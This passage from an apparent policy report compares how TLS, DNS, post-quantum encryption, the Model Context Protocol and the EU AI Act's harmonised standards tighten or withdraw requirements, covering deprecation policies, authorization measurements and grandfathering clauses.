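Many servers continued to accept the old versions. Around the time of the ban, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet security, found that the share of public web servers supporting them had not fallen significantly in six months. Browser makers had pressured only sites that had nothing newer. A server that supports both TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.2 loses no visitors by keeping TLS 1.0, so its owner still has little reason to turn it off.

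### Who could force the change and who paid for it

The IETF could forbid TLS 1.0 but had no power to disconnect those who kept using it. The card council had power over businesses that take card payments, but its rule did not cover connections that used TLS for purposes other than security. Browser makers could stop most visitors from reaching almost any website. Netcraft called them the web's "gate-keepers" and noted that they had used this power before, for instance to penalise sites without encryption.

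The four companies needed to act together, however, because if only one browser had refused to open 850,000 websites, its users could have switched to a rival. This is the first mover's problem in the switching model. A common date largely removed this risk, and Thompson mentioned it when asking colleagues to approve the removal. Makers of smaller browsers had little say. When somebody asked whether Samsung and others had joined the plan, Langley replied that they were welcome to, but many would presumably get the change anyway through Chromium, the Google-led code that their browsers are built on.

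Browser makers mainly had to do some engineering work and deal with complaints, while most of the burden fell on others. Site owners had to update or replace their servers, and visitors lost access to sites whose owners did nothing. People could also lose access to the settings of some household devices, because they often change them through a web page stored on the device. If the manufacturer no longer issues updates, the owner may have to keep an old browser or buy a new device.

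The people who had to pay for the change seem to have influenced the card council more than they influenced the browser makers. The council gave businesses two extra years after consulting their trade associations. The browser makers gave website owners about 17 months' notice, and added a few months only because of a pandemic. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that a deadline is more likely to hold if those who set it do not depend on those who must meet it.

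AI may have no equivalent of the browser makers. A cloud platform or a payment network could refuse to deal with agents that fail a safety standard, much as a browser refuses to connect to an old server. But several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so a stricter standard would often burden their own products.

### The DNS flag day

The organisers of the DNS flag day, set for 1 February 2019, openly intended to shift the burden. When a server or its firewall ignored a query that used EDNS, a DNS extension, the resolver (the program that looks up a website's address) waited and then tried again without EDNS, much as browsers used to retry with older versions of TLS.

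Špaček and Surý (2019), in *DNS flag days (plural!)*, objected that this workaround penalised everyone who followed the standard and gave operators of non-compliant servers no reason to fix them. Once the main makers of resolver software and several large operators removed the workaround, their resolvers would treat a server that ignored EDNS queries as dead.

Three months before the date, the organisers tested 23 million domains. They found that 14.9% were already dead and that the change would raise this to 20.6%, an increase of about 1.3 million domains. The number of domains that worked slowly would fall by almost exactly as much, so the workaround had been keeping those domains working. Two hosting companies were responsible for 61% of the affected domains and ten for 85%, so the organisers could prevent most of the damage by persuading ten companies.

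They also published an online test. ISC, which makes the widely used resolver BIND, reports in *DNS Flag Day, was it a success?* that about 4.8 million domains were tested in January 2019 alone. More than 96% of the million most popular sites already passed the basic tests at the start of 2017. The rest improved very slowly until the last month before the deadline, when progress sped up sharply.

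In May 2019, Špaček and Surý reported that operators had fixed the vast majority of domains, that the rest were largely unused, and that support lines had received few calls. They had helped organise the event, so they were not neutral, but a large failure would have been hard to hide.

DNS Flag Day was more gradual than its name suggests. In *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019), APNIC found that the latest releases of two major resolvers, BIND and Unbound, still tolerated faulty servers on the day. BIND stopped tolerating them on 27 February. Dupuy (2019) explained in *Google Public DNS participation in DNS Flag Day* that Google had removed the workarounds from only some of its resolvers by 1 February. Administrators elsewhere would switch when they next updated their software. ISC later conceded that "flag day" had exaggerated how sudden the change was, but thought the shared date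 had served its purpose. Organisers can apparently get much of the benefit of a common deadline without making everyone switch at once.

The two withdrawals cut off different kinds of servers. According to the official DNS Flag Day website, software that correctly followed the original 1987 DNS standard would keep working, even without EDNS. Only noncompliant servers had to change. But a site that browsers cut off in 2020 might have complied with the TLS standard when its owner set it up. A stricter AI safety requirement would usually resemble the withdrawal of TLS 1.0, because products that met the previous version would fail it. Their suppliers would have a better claim to extra time than the operators of faulty DNS servers did.

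### TLS 1.2 after the freeze

Most servers still support TLS 1.2, which is now an old version. The feature freeze of July 2026 gives their owners a new reason to move to TLS 1.3, because new kinds of encryption will be added only to that version. *TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze*, by Salz and Aviram, lets the TLS working group decide which security fixes are urgent enough for an exception. The freeze does not cover DTLS, the variant of TLS used for some calls and video.

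Good figures for the current use of each version are scarce. *TLS 1.0 Inches Closer to Full Retirement (Nearly a Decade Later)*, by the web security company Reflectiz, reports that 99.9% of websites support TLS 1.2, 70.1% support TLS 1.3 and 30% support TLS 1.1. Reflectiz's own data, which is smaller but more recent, shows lower support for the old versions, at 24% for TLS 1.1 and 23% for TLS 1.0. These figures probably predate 2026. They describe what servers accept, but ordinary web visits should almost never use TLS 1.0 or 1.1 because the main browsers no longer offer them.

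A newer change to web encryption, post-quantum key agreement, gives a better indication of how many connections use TLS 1.3 because it works only in that version. Cloudflare reports that 73% of human connections to its network use post-quantum key agreement, so at least 73% use TLS 1.3.

### Is the move to post-quantum encryption faster?

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the mathematics that TLS has traditionally used to agree on secret keys and to check a website's identity. Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand such a machine. Replacing key agreement is more urgent, because somebody could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later.

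Key agreement has changed quickly. The US standards agency NIST published its main post-quantum standard for it in August 2024, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported Cloudflare's figure of 73% in December 2026, 28 months later. TLS 1.2 took more than five years just to reach every major browser.

Cloudflare's figure covers only the connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare, which often makes a second connection to the website's own server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that the second connection may use a different method and that Cloudflare measures the two in different units. Polylane's *Are we post-quantum?*, which counts websites instead, rated 75% of 16,303 sites as ready. Amazon, Wikipedia, Netflix and GitHub were among those that were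 not, so large companies do not always move early.

One likely reason for the speed is that browsers could add the new method without cutting off servers that lacked it. Browsers offer it alongside the old one, and a server that doesn't recognise it picks the old one. When Chrome turned on an early version by default in 2024, the longer opening message broke connections to some servers, a kind of fault that Kario had warned about in 2016. But most servers ignored the unfamiliar option, as they should.

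A few large companies also control much of the web's traffic, as they did when TLS 1.3 arrived. Browsers update themselves, and Cloudflare can enable a feature for many websites at once. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) announced that customers could see in their traffic reports whether their sites use post-quantum encryption. Housley had recommended in 2015 that software include a way to measure a shift like this from old encryption to new.

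Official deadlines may have helped, although the most distant one was not very demanding. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035. *How ready is the Internet for the post-quantum transition?* (Grooten, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has since urged those who own, run or supply national security systems to begin the transition immediately. Cloudflare has moved its own migration target from 2029 to the end of 2027.

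Progress on authenticating websites has been much slower. UNSW's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of one million public web addresses between July 2025 and March 2026, found that one post-quantum method of key agreement dominated while authentication lagged. Even the connections in Cloudflare's 73% still rely on traditional certificates. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027.

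Certificates are harder to change because certification authorities, browser makers and website operators all have to act, and some certificates are meant to last many years. Post-quantum signatures are large as well, and the smallest in NIST's main standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today. The danger is also less immediate, since an attacker cannot use a future quantum computer to impersonate a website in a connection that has already ended.

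The web is therefore adding post-quantum key agreement much faster than it added TLS 1.2, but it has not begun withdrawing the older method, the step that took so long with TLS 1.0. Browsers still accept the older method from servers that offer nothing else. Refusing it now would cut off about a quarter of the websites in Polylane's scan, compared with the 6% of sites that lacked TLS 1.2 when the browser makers announced their deadline in 2018.

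## Raising requirements in the Model Context Protocol for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents a standard way to use outside tools and data. As with TLS, a stricter version can cut off systems that have not updated. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and in July 2026 its maintainers published a revision that older software could not use.

### Hosts, servers and dated revisions

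A user might ask an AI assistant to find unpaid invoices and email the customers. The assistant's application, called the host, runs a separate client for each outside service, here the accounting system and email. Each client connects to a server, which sends back a list of tools such as "search invoices" or "send message". The AI model picks a tool, and the client passes the request to the server. Some servers are programs on the user's computer, while others are remote web services. The March 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent.

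The protocol has had five revisions, named by date: 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28. When the fifth came out, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most developers use to build clients and servers. The number of users is certainly far smaller, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

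Anyone can suggest a change by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and a group of Core Maintainers decides which to accept. Until 2026 they had no regular timetable for releases. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced releases every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for the next release, and in the final month before each release the maintainers will accept only critical fixes.

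### Which safety clauses became stricter

The first revision recommended human approval of tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024) states that there SHOULD always be a human able to refuse a call, and that applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. The June 2025 revision, in Model Context Protocol (2025), and the November 2025 revision, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), use the same keyword. The latest revision, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), repeats the original sentences word for word.

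A MUST would be hard to enforce here, because the prompt appears inside the host and the server cannot detect whether anybody read it. Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent approve almost all prompts, which gives the maintainers a reason not to insist on them. A draft MCP extension for transferring files, which Model Context Protocol described in November 2026, already allows for agents that work alone. The host asks the user before it sends a file, but if no user is present, it follows the agent's policy. The weakness of the tools clause is that a host can skip the prompt, run no automated check in its place and still conform.

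Authorization has also kept its original keyword, OPTIONAL. In MCP, authorization means checking that a client has permission to use a server, normally through OAuth, the system behind many "Sign in with" buttons. The March 2025 revision made it OPTIONAL, as did the June revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the November revision (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, 2025). WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, confirms that it is still OPTIONAL in the July 2026 revision.

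There is a good reason not to require the OAuth procedure everywhere, since a server on the user's own computer can take its credentials directly from that computer. The specification advises such servers not to use the procedure, while remote servers on the web SHOULD follow it. But a remote server can omit authorization altogether and still conform, even if it can delete files. The tools page has stated since 2024 that servers MUST "implement proper access controls", but it gives no test for what counts as proper.

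Authorization is optional, but the rules for developers who use it have become much stricter. Model Context Protocol (2025), the list of changes for June 2025, required clients to state which server they want an access token for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain a token meant for another. By mid-July 2026, the authorization page of Model Context Protocol also required servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them.

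The clearest case of a recommendation becoming a requirement concerns when a server may send requests to the user. For example, a server may need to ask "Delete 3 files?" in the middle of a task. Earlier revisions recommended that servers ask only while handling a request from the client. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the near-final draft, announced that this was now required, so users would never see a prompt "out of nowhere".

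The maintainers changed the message format at the same time. A server used to send its question over a connection that the client held open. Now it answers the client's request with a list of questions, and the client repeats the request with the answers attached. A server that follows the new format cannot send an unexpected question, so the format largely enforces the rule.

| Clause | Earlier level | July 2026 revision |
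|---|---|---|
| A human can refuse tool calls | SHOULD from November 2024 | SHOULD |
| Authorization as a whole | OPTIONAL from March 2025 | OPTIONAL |
| Clients that use authorization name the server a token is for | MUST from June 2025 | MUST |
| Servers question users only while handling a client's request | Recommended | Required |
| Dynamic Client Registration | SHOULD in March 2025, MAY by mid-July 2026 | Deprecated |

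Dynamic Client Registration lets a client register with an authorization server it has never used before. The maintainers strongly recommended it in 2025, but they now prefer that the client publish a description of itself at a web address. The old method still works, but developers who followed the 2025 recommendation will eventually have to replace that code.

### Advance notice of the "iss" check

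When a user logs in to connect a client to a server, an authorization server sends the client a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. A client may use many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. The "iss" parameter, short for issuer, identifies the authorization server that sent the response, so the client can detect when it isn't the one it expected.

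According to the July 2026 list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), authorization servers SHOULD include "iss" in their responses. If "iss" is present, the client MUST compare it with the issuer on record before exchanging the code; if it is absent, the client can still accept the response. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post describes this check as closing a security hole, but the check can do so only when the authorization server sends "iss".

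The maintainers plan to deal with the remaining cases later. In the release-candidate post, they wrote that a future version would expect clients to reject responses without "iss", and asked authorization servers to start sending it now. Like the IETF's SHOULD+ label, this signals a future requirement without giving a date. The earliest regular opportunity for the change is March 2027.

The notice has an advantage over a bare SHOULD+ because clients already have to include code that checks "iss", so tightening the rule will only change what they do when a response lacks it. Reaching the operators of authorization servers will be harder. Many of them work for companies that provide logins for all kinds of software, and they may never read an MCP blog post. Client makers could count the responses that lack "iss" before they reject any, much as Google counted TLS 1.0 connections.

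### The 2026 deprecation policy

For its first 18 months, MCP had no rules for withdrawing a feature. The maintainers added batching, a way to send several requests together, in March 2025 and removed it in June without a deprecation period. They called HTTP+SSE, an older way to send messages over the web, "deprecated" but gave no removal date. They called two other options "soft-deprecated", and it was unclear whether that meant something different.

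Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, proposed a common procedure, also known as SEP-2596. The maintainers adopted it before the July release. Every feature is now in one of three states:

| State | Meaning | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The feature is in the current revision | Follow its requirements |
| Deprecated | The feature still works, but the maintainers have scheduled it for removal | Leave it out of new products and move existing ones off it |
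| Removed | The maintainers have deleted it from the draft of the next revision | Do not rely on it in products built for that revision |

Deprecating a feature requires a SEP. The original text allows deprecation if another feature has replaced the old one, if the feature creates a risk that nobody can fix in place, or if hardly anyone uses it. The maintained version, Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, also allows any other reason that the Core Maintainers consider appropriate. The SEP must identify the feature, explain the decision and how developers can migrate, and set a minimum waiting period. Any replacement must already be Active when the deprecation takes effect.

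The waiting period is at least twelve months from the release of the revision that first marks the feature as Deprecated. The maintainers can then remove the feature in the next revision. Roots, Sampling and Logging became Deprecated on 28 July 2026. Their twelve months end on 28 July 2027, but under the new timetable the next release after that is due on 28 September, so developers should have at least 14 months.

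The maintainers can shorten the period between deprecating a feature and removing it if the feature poses an active security risk. There must be a published security advisory or documented attacks, and no fix that would let people keep using the feature. The period must still be at least ninety days. Deprecation and removal normally happen when a revision comes out, and regular revisions will be six months apart, so the maintainers would have to publish an extra revision to remove a feature after ninety days.

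The policy also sets requirements for the official "Tier 1" SDKs, which cover TypeScript, Python, Go and C#. In its next release, each SDK MUST mark the deprecated feature in its code, with the earliest removal date where the programming language permits. It SHOULD also display a warning when a program uses the feature. An SDK that persistently fails to mark deprecated features can lose its Tier 1 status. These markings and warnings reach developers who never read the specification, but not those who write their own MCP code without an official SDK.

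The maintainers gave several reasons for choosing twelve months. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, large companies that use MCP described supporting old versions indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt". The maintainers also did not want to promise more than a year because agents were changing so quickly. Twelve months covers two release cycles, one for the SDKs to add migration support and one for everyone else to adopt it. Removal is never automatic, so the maintainers can keep a deprecated feature longer if people still need it.

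Delimarsky listed some problems the policy leaves open. The project has no shared data on which features people use, so it relies on what SDK maintainers report. It has not settled how long an SDK must support each revision. A developer who rarely updates could therefore go from an SDK released before the deprecation to one released after the removal, and never see the warning. MCP messages also can't carry a warning that the recipient is using a deprecated feature.

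The policy slows removals from MCP but sets no notice period for adding a MUST. It treats required behaviour as a feature, so the maintainers would normally need at least a year to delete a safety requirement. They could add one in the next release, as they did with the rule on server questions. This makes the written rules easier to tighten than to loosen, although companies that had no warning may take longer to comply.

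### Does removal need a second proposal?

The official pages are inconsistent about whether removing a Deprecated feature requires a new SEP. According to the release-candidate post, removing Roots, Sampling or Logging "will require a separate SEP". The MCP PHP SDK's *Deprecation policy* also describes deprecation and removal as separate proposals.

Under the policy, removing a deprecated feature does not require its own SEP. According to the final text of SEP-2596, preserved in Model Context Protocol, the community debates whether to retire a feature when it considers the deprecation, so a second proposal would add only paperwork. The Core Maintainers decide on the removal while preparing a release, after confirming that any replacement is still Active. They need a new SEP only to change the original decision, for example to extend the waiting period or restore the feature.

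The policy text should take precedence, since the blog post only summarises it, but the error could still mislead developers. Those who plan to migrate when the removal proposal appears may wait for a document that the maintainers are not required to write.

### What the July 2026 revision broke

The most disruptive change in the new revision did not go through the new policy. MCP clients and servers used to begin with a handshake, in which they agreed on a revision, and then kept a session open. As Zuplo points out, the maintainers removed both outright, without deprecating them first. Each request now includes the revision it uses and the client's abilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. Companies that run remote servers had asked for this because sessions made it difficult to spread work across several machines.

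In *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions*, Priyadarshini (2026) warned that a program using only the new revision of the protocol cannot communicate with one using only an old revision, whichever of them is the client. Four months after the release, in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, Tiwari (2026) reported that the failure people encountered in practice was an old client getting an error from a server that accepted only the new revision. Tiwari advised owners of public servers to keep supporting old revisions.

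The amount of work depends on the server. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation project that hosts MCP, expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates. Servers that depend on sessions, long-running tasks or an open web browser needed a broader design review. Developers who had adopted Tasks, an experimental feature from November 2025, had to move to a redesigned version. None of these accounts gives a figure for the work, but the maintainers acknowledged "some migration cost", especially for developers who relied on session identifiers.

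Deprecation can also shift running costs. With Sampling, a server could request that the client run a query on the client's own AI model, so the server's builder did not need an account with an AI company. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that without Sampling, the builder has to arrange and pay for the model.

Supporting both revisions reduces the disruption. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a client that first tries the new method and falls back to the old handshake if necessary. This creates a weakness similar to one browsers had with TLS. A server could falsely report that it supports only an old revision, which recommended but did not require a limit on unexpected questions to the user. The client's developer can prevent this by applying the stricter rule to old connections as well.

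The maintainers do not want breaking changes to become normal. They expect developers who adopt the July revision to be able to use later ones without rewriting the code that handles connections. New features will usually begin as optional extensions and may never enter the main specification. This helps compatibility, but a safety feature introduced this way would apply only to developers who chose to adopt it.

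### What people have deployed

There seems to be no public count of how many clients and servers use each revision. The best substitute is *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, from September 2025, which examined 8,401 projects. It found that only 27.9% of clients had adopted the new method of carrying messages over the web, while HTTP+SSE remained common. It classified more than half of all projects as abandoned or of little value. Nobody is likely to update the abandoned servers, but perhaps few people still need them.

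All four Tier 1 SDKs supported the July 2026 revision on the day of its release, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reported that cloud platforms and tool vendors announced support within days. Developers could therefore use the new revision, but these announcements do not show how many did. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that many organisations do not control every client that connects to their servers, so the servers often have to support both the old and new versions.

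Researchers have better data on authorization, though they measured different things:

| Date | Servers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 119 of 1,862 servers found on the internet | All revealed their tools without authentication |
| December 2025 | Servers exposed on the internet | About 1,000 had no authorization |
| May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% offered tools without authentication |
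| August 2026 | 414 servers | 91.8% did not use OAuth |

Goldberg reported the first result in *Exposing the Unseen*. The second comes from the security company Bitsight, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). In *It's 2 AM*, Bitsight's Cruz suggested a link between the exposed servers and the words "optional authorization" in the specification. That is plausible, but many owners may have put a test server online without reading the specification.

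The two results from 2026, about 41% and 92%, measure different things, so the increase does not mean that security got worse. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) counted servers that anyone could use without credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted servers without OAuth, some of which had other protection, such as a fixed token that works like a password. In the cases its researchers reported to developers, however, these tokens were often predictable or even empty.

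*Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools, from a wider group of 640 servers, that appeared to run commands on the server's computer and required no credentials. An attacker who could reach one of these tools could have taken control of the computer with an ordinary MCP request. None of these studies weighted servers by how many people use them.

Official records fill few of these gaps. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry has no field for a server's tools, so an auditor could not use it to find the servers that can delete files or to notice that a harmless server had gained a dangerous tool.

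### Is MCP ossifying?

MCP's specification has not ossified. Its maintainers published five revisions in less than 21 months, whereas TLS took 19 years to reach its fourth version. The fifth MCP revision replaced the protocol's connection method. The official SDKs make such changes easier, because updating one SDK can help thousands of developers.

Deployed systems change more slowly. Clients were still using HTTP+SSE months after its replacement arrived, and public servers now have to support both old and new revisions. The maintainers have promised fewer breaking changes while the installed base is growing, which may make another change as large as the one in July 2026 difficult. When the project published its list of deprecated features in May 2026, it reported that the maintainers had not yet removed anything under the policy. HTTP+SSE will be an early test of the policy. SEP-2596 allowed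 the maintainers to remove it three months after the policy became final, but the July release post gives developers a year.

There are reasons besides the installed base to keep authorization OPTIONAL. Local servers need an exception, and a public weather service may have nothing to protect. But if the maintainers had required authorization for every remote server in May 2026, at least two-fifths of those in the study would not have complied. Fewer would fail a rule that covered only servers that can run commands or change data.

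Even then, the maintainers could not force anyone to comply. The makers of popular hosts have more power, since they could refuse to connect to a dangerous server that lacks authorization, much as browsers refused TLS 1.0. But an attacker can use a different client, so the server would remain open to attack until its owner added authorization or shut the server down.

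## How law can freeze AI safety requirements

MCP's maintainers can tighten their specification in the next release without outside approval. But when a law relies on a standard, a stricter edition usually has no legal effect until a public authority adopts it. Lawmakers can also exempt products already on sale, or write into law numbers that soon go out of date. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has all of these features.

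### How a technical standard gains legal force

The AI Act puts most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Many of these duties are broad. A high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, for example, but the Act gives no figure. The technical detail comes from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their work gains legal force in several steps:

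1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. Lawyers call the result a harmonised standard.
2. A technical committee writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies may follow it, but it has no special legal effect yet.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If the two match, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
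5. From then on, authorities have to presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of a standard to check that it accurately reflects the Act, so a published standard can still fail to gain legal force.

A company can show that its system meets the Act without using the standard, but then it has to make the whole case itself. An authority can challenge a system that conforms to the standard, but it needs evidence that the system breaks the law. Companies that make certain biometric systems have another reason to follow harmonised standards, which can spare them an outside assessment. Most companies will probably treat the standard as the legal minimum.

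### Dated and undated references

When the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard, it refers to a particular edition. In a recent decision on product data, for instance, it assessed six standards, each with the year 2026 in its number, and the presumption of conformity began when it published their references. If CEN and CENELEC issued a stricter edition of one of them in 2029, a company that followed the 2026 edition would keep the presumption until the Commission withdrew the old reference.

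The European Commission often gives manufacturers time to redesign their products when a standard changes. When it replaced a 2019 list of standards for consumer products, it either confirmed each old reference or set a date for withdrawing it. References due for withdrawal kept their legal effect until that date. A product can therefore be lawful under an edition of a standard that the responsible committee has already replaced.

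US federal agencies can generally refer only to a specific edition of a standard, so each update needs a new decision. Without one, a rule can keep referring to an old edition for decades. For example, a US workplace safety rule requires mobile cranes built since August 1971 to meet the 1968 edition of an industry standard, and regulators left that reference in place for more than fifty years.

An undated reference would avoid this delay, since the law would always refer to the latest edition. But a private committee could then change what the law requires without any public authority approving the change. The committee's members often work for the companies that have to comply, and they could loosen a requirement as easily as tighten it. Companies could also be in breach as soon as a new edition is published, like suppliers whose contracts use undated references. A dated reference protects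 the public from a bad new edition, but it also keeps a bad existing edition in force for longer.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards can respond to new technology faster than government regulation can. They acknowledge that detailed specifications are more useful to developers but go out of date sooner. They mainly compare voluntary standards with traditional regulation, but the EU system combines the two, so a standards committee that works quickly may still have to wait for the Commission.

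### The AI Act's standards in late 2026

So far the AI Act has had too few standards for any to become outdated. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference. The standard covers quality management, or the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of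 the Act. A company could therefore meet the standard in full and still have to show separately that its system is accurate and secure.

Other standards are less advanced:

| Subject | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Reference published in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026, with publication then planned for January 2027 |
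| General-purpose AI models | None | The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 |

The entries for the two drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026).

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final vote if national bodies supported the draft at the comment stage. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication. Suppose a national body comments that a security test is too easy. The first edition could still include that test, and the Commission could give it legal force. Correcting the test would require a new edition, another Commission review and another reference. CEN and CENELEC called the shortcut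 exceptional and temporary. It may be better than having no standard, but it makes prompt revision more important.

Outsiders may find it hard to press for that revision. After a complaint called for public minutes and working documents, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the development of AI standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

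The Commission has also proposed speeding up standards development as a whole. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that new rules would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission could use its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback, and companies could rely on interim documents while committees finished the full standard. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. Even four years is a long time for AI, since MCP went through five revisions in less than two years.

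### Which existing systems the AI Act exempts

The missing standards helped delay the law itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postpones the rules on high-risk systems for reasons that include late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

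The Omnibus also changed the Act's main grandfathering clause, Article 111(2). A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. It is now the date the rules start to apply, so postponing the rules also gave companies longer to bring exempt systems to market.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules originally due | Rules now due | Extra time to qualify for the exemption |
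|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

Suppose a company called Alder sells software that ranks job applicants. It makes its first sale on 15 November 2027 and sells an identical copy to another employer on 15 December. The rules start to apply between the two sales, but both copies are exempt. This is because, according to a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Omnibus, the exemption depends on the date of the first unit of a "type and model". If a rival called Birch first sells an equivalent product on 15 December, Birch has to comply in full.

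| Sale | Position under Article 111(2) |
|---|---|
| Alder's first copy, 15 November 2027 | Exempt |
| Alder's identical copy, 15 December 2027 | Exempt |
| Alder's identical copy, 2032 | Exempt |
| Birch's equivalent product, first sold on 15 December 2027 | Must comply |
| Alder's product after a significant redesign in 2028 | Must comply |
| Alder's product, if intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

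*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same reading of the clause. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so a court could still interpret the Article 111(2) exemption more narrowly.

The rule gives companies a reason to sell at least one copy before the deadline. The exemption may also last longer for software than for machinery, because Alder can keep making copies at almost no cost. But many companies update their software every few weeks, and an update could end the exemption.

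The Act is vague about which updates would do so. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. But an exempt system has never had one. Moving a button would clearly not count as a significant change, and replacing the underlying AI model probably would. A correction that makes the software rank older applicants more fairly could be hard to classify. If Alder's lawyers thought it might count, the company would have a reason to delay an improvement that lawmakers would have welcomed.

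The exemption does not protect a system from the Act's outright prohibitions, data protection law or discrimination claims. The Omnibus added a prohibition on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the Omnibus became law, and it applied to older systems as well. The Omnibus also gave existing image, audio and text generators until that date to label their output as artificial. EU law can therefore change quickly for existing products when lawmakers set a deadline instead of granting an exemption.

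### Did exempting old power plants keep them running?

The US Clean Air Act provides evidence about what such exemptions do over decades. In 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set national emission limits for new industrial plants. Older plants were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution. In 1977, Congress extended this approach by requiring permits with strict pollution controls for new plants and major modifications. Many lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and close.

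Building a new power plant now meant paying for pollution controls that an old one did not need, so keeping the old one became more attractive. In a 1993 article, the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue used data on 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983 to estimate that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by roughly three years. The estimate depends on their model having correctly separated this effect from the effects of slower growth in electricity demand and higher borrowing costs in the 1970s.

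However, they did not find that this ageing significantly increased emissions, perhaps because some old plants were not much dirtier than new ones or ran less often. So an exemption can keep old equipment in use without doing measurable harm. Regulation as a whole reduced pollution over the same period.

The permit rules also discouraged owners from modifying existing plants, according to a 2004 study of New York State factories in the 1980s by John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone. The study found little evidence that the rules affected closures. The boundary between a modification and routine maintenance caused years of dispute. In 1999, the federal government sued several utilities for doing large renovations without permits, while the companies maintained that the work was routine.

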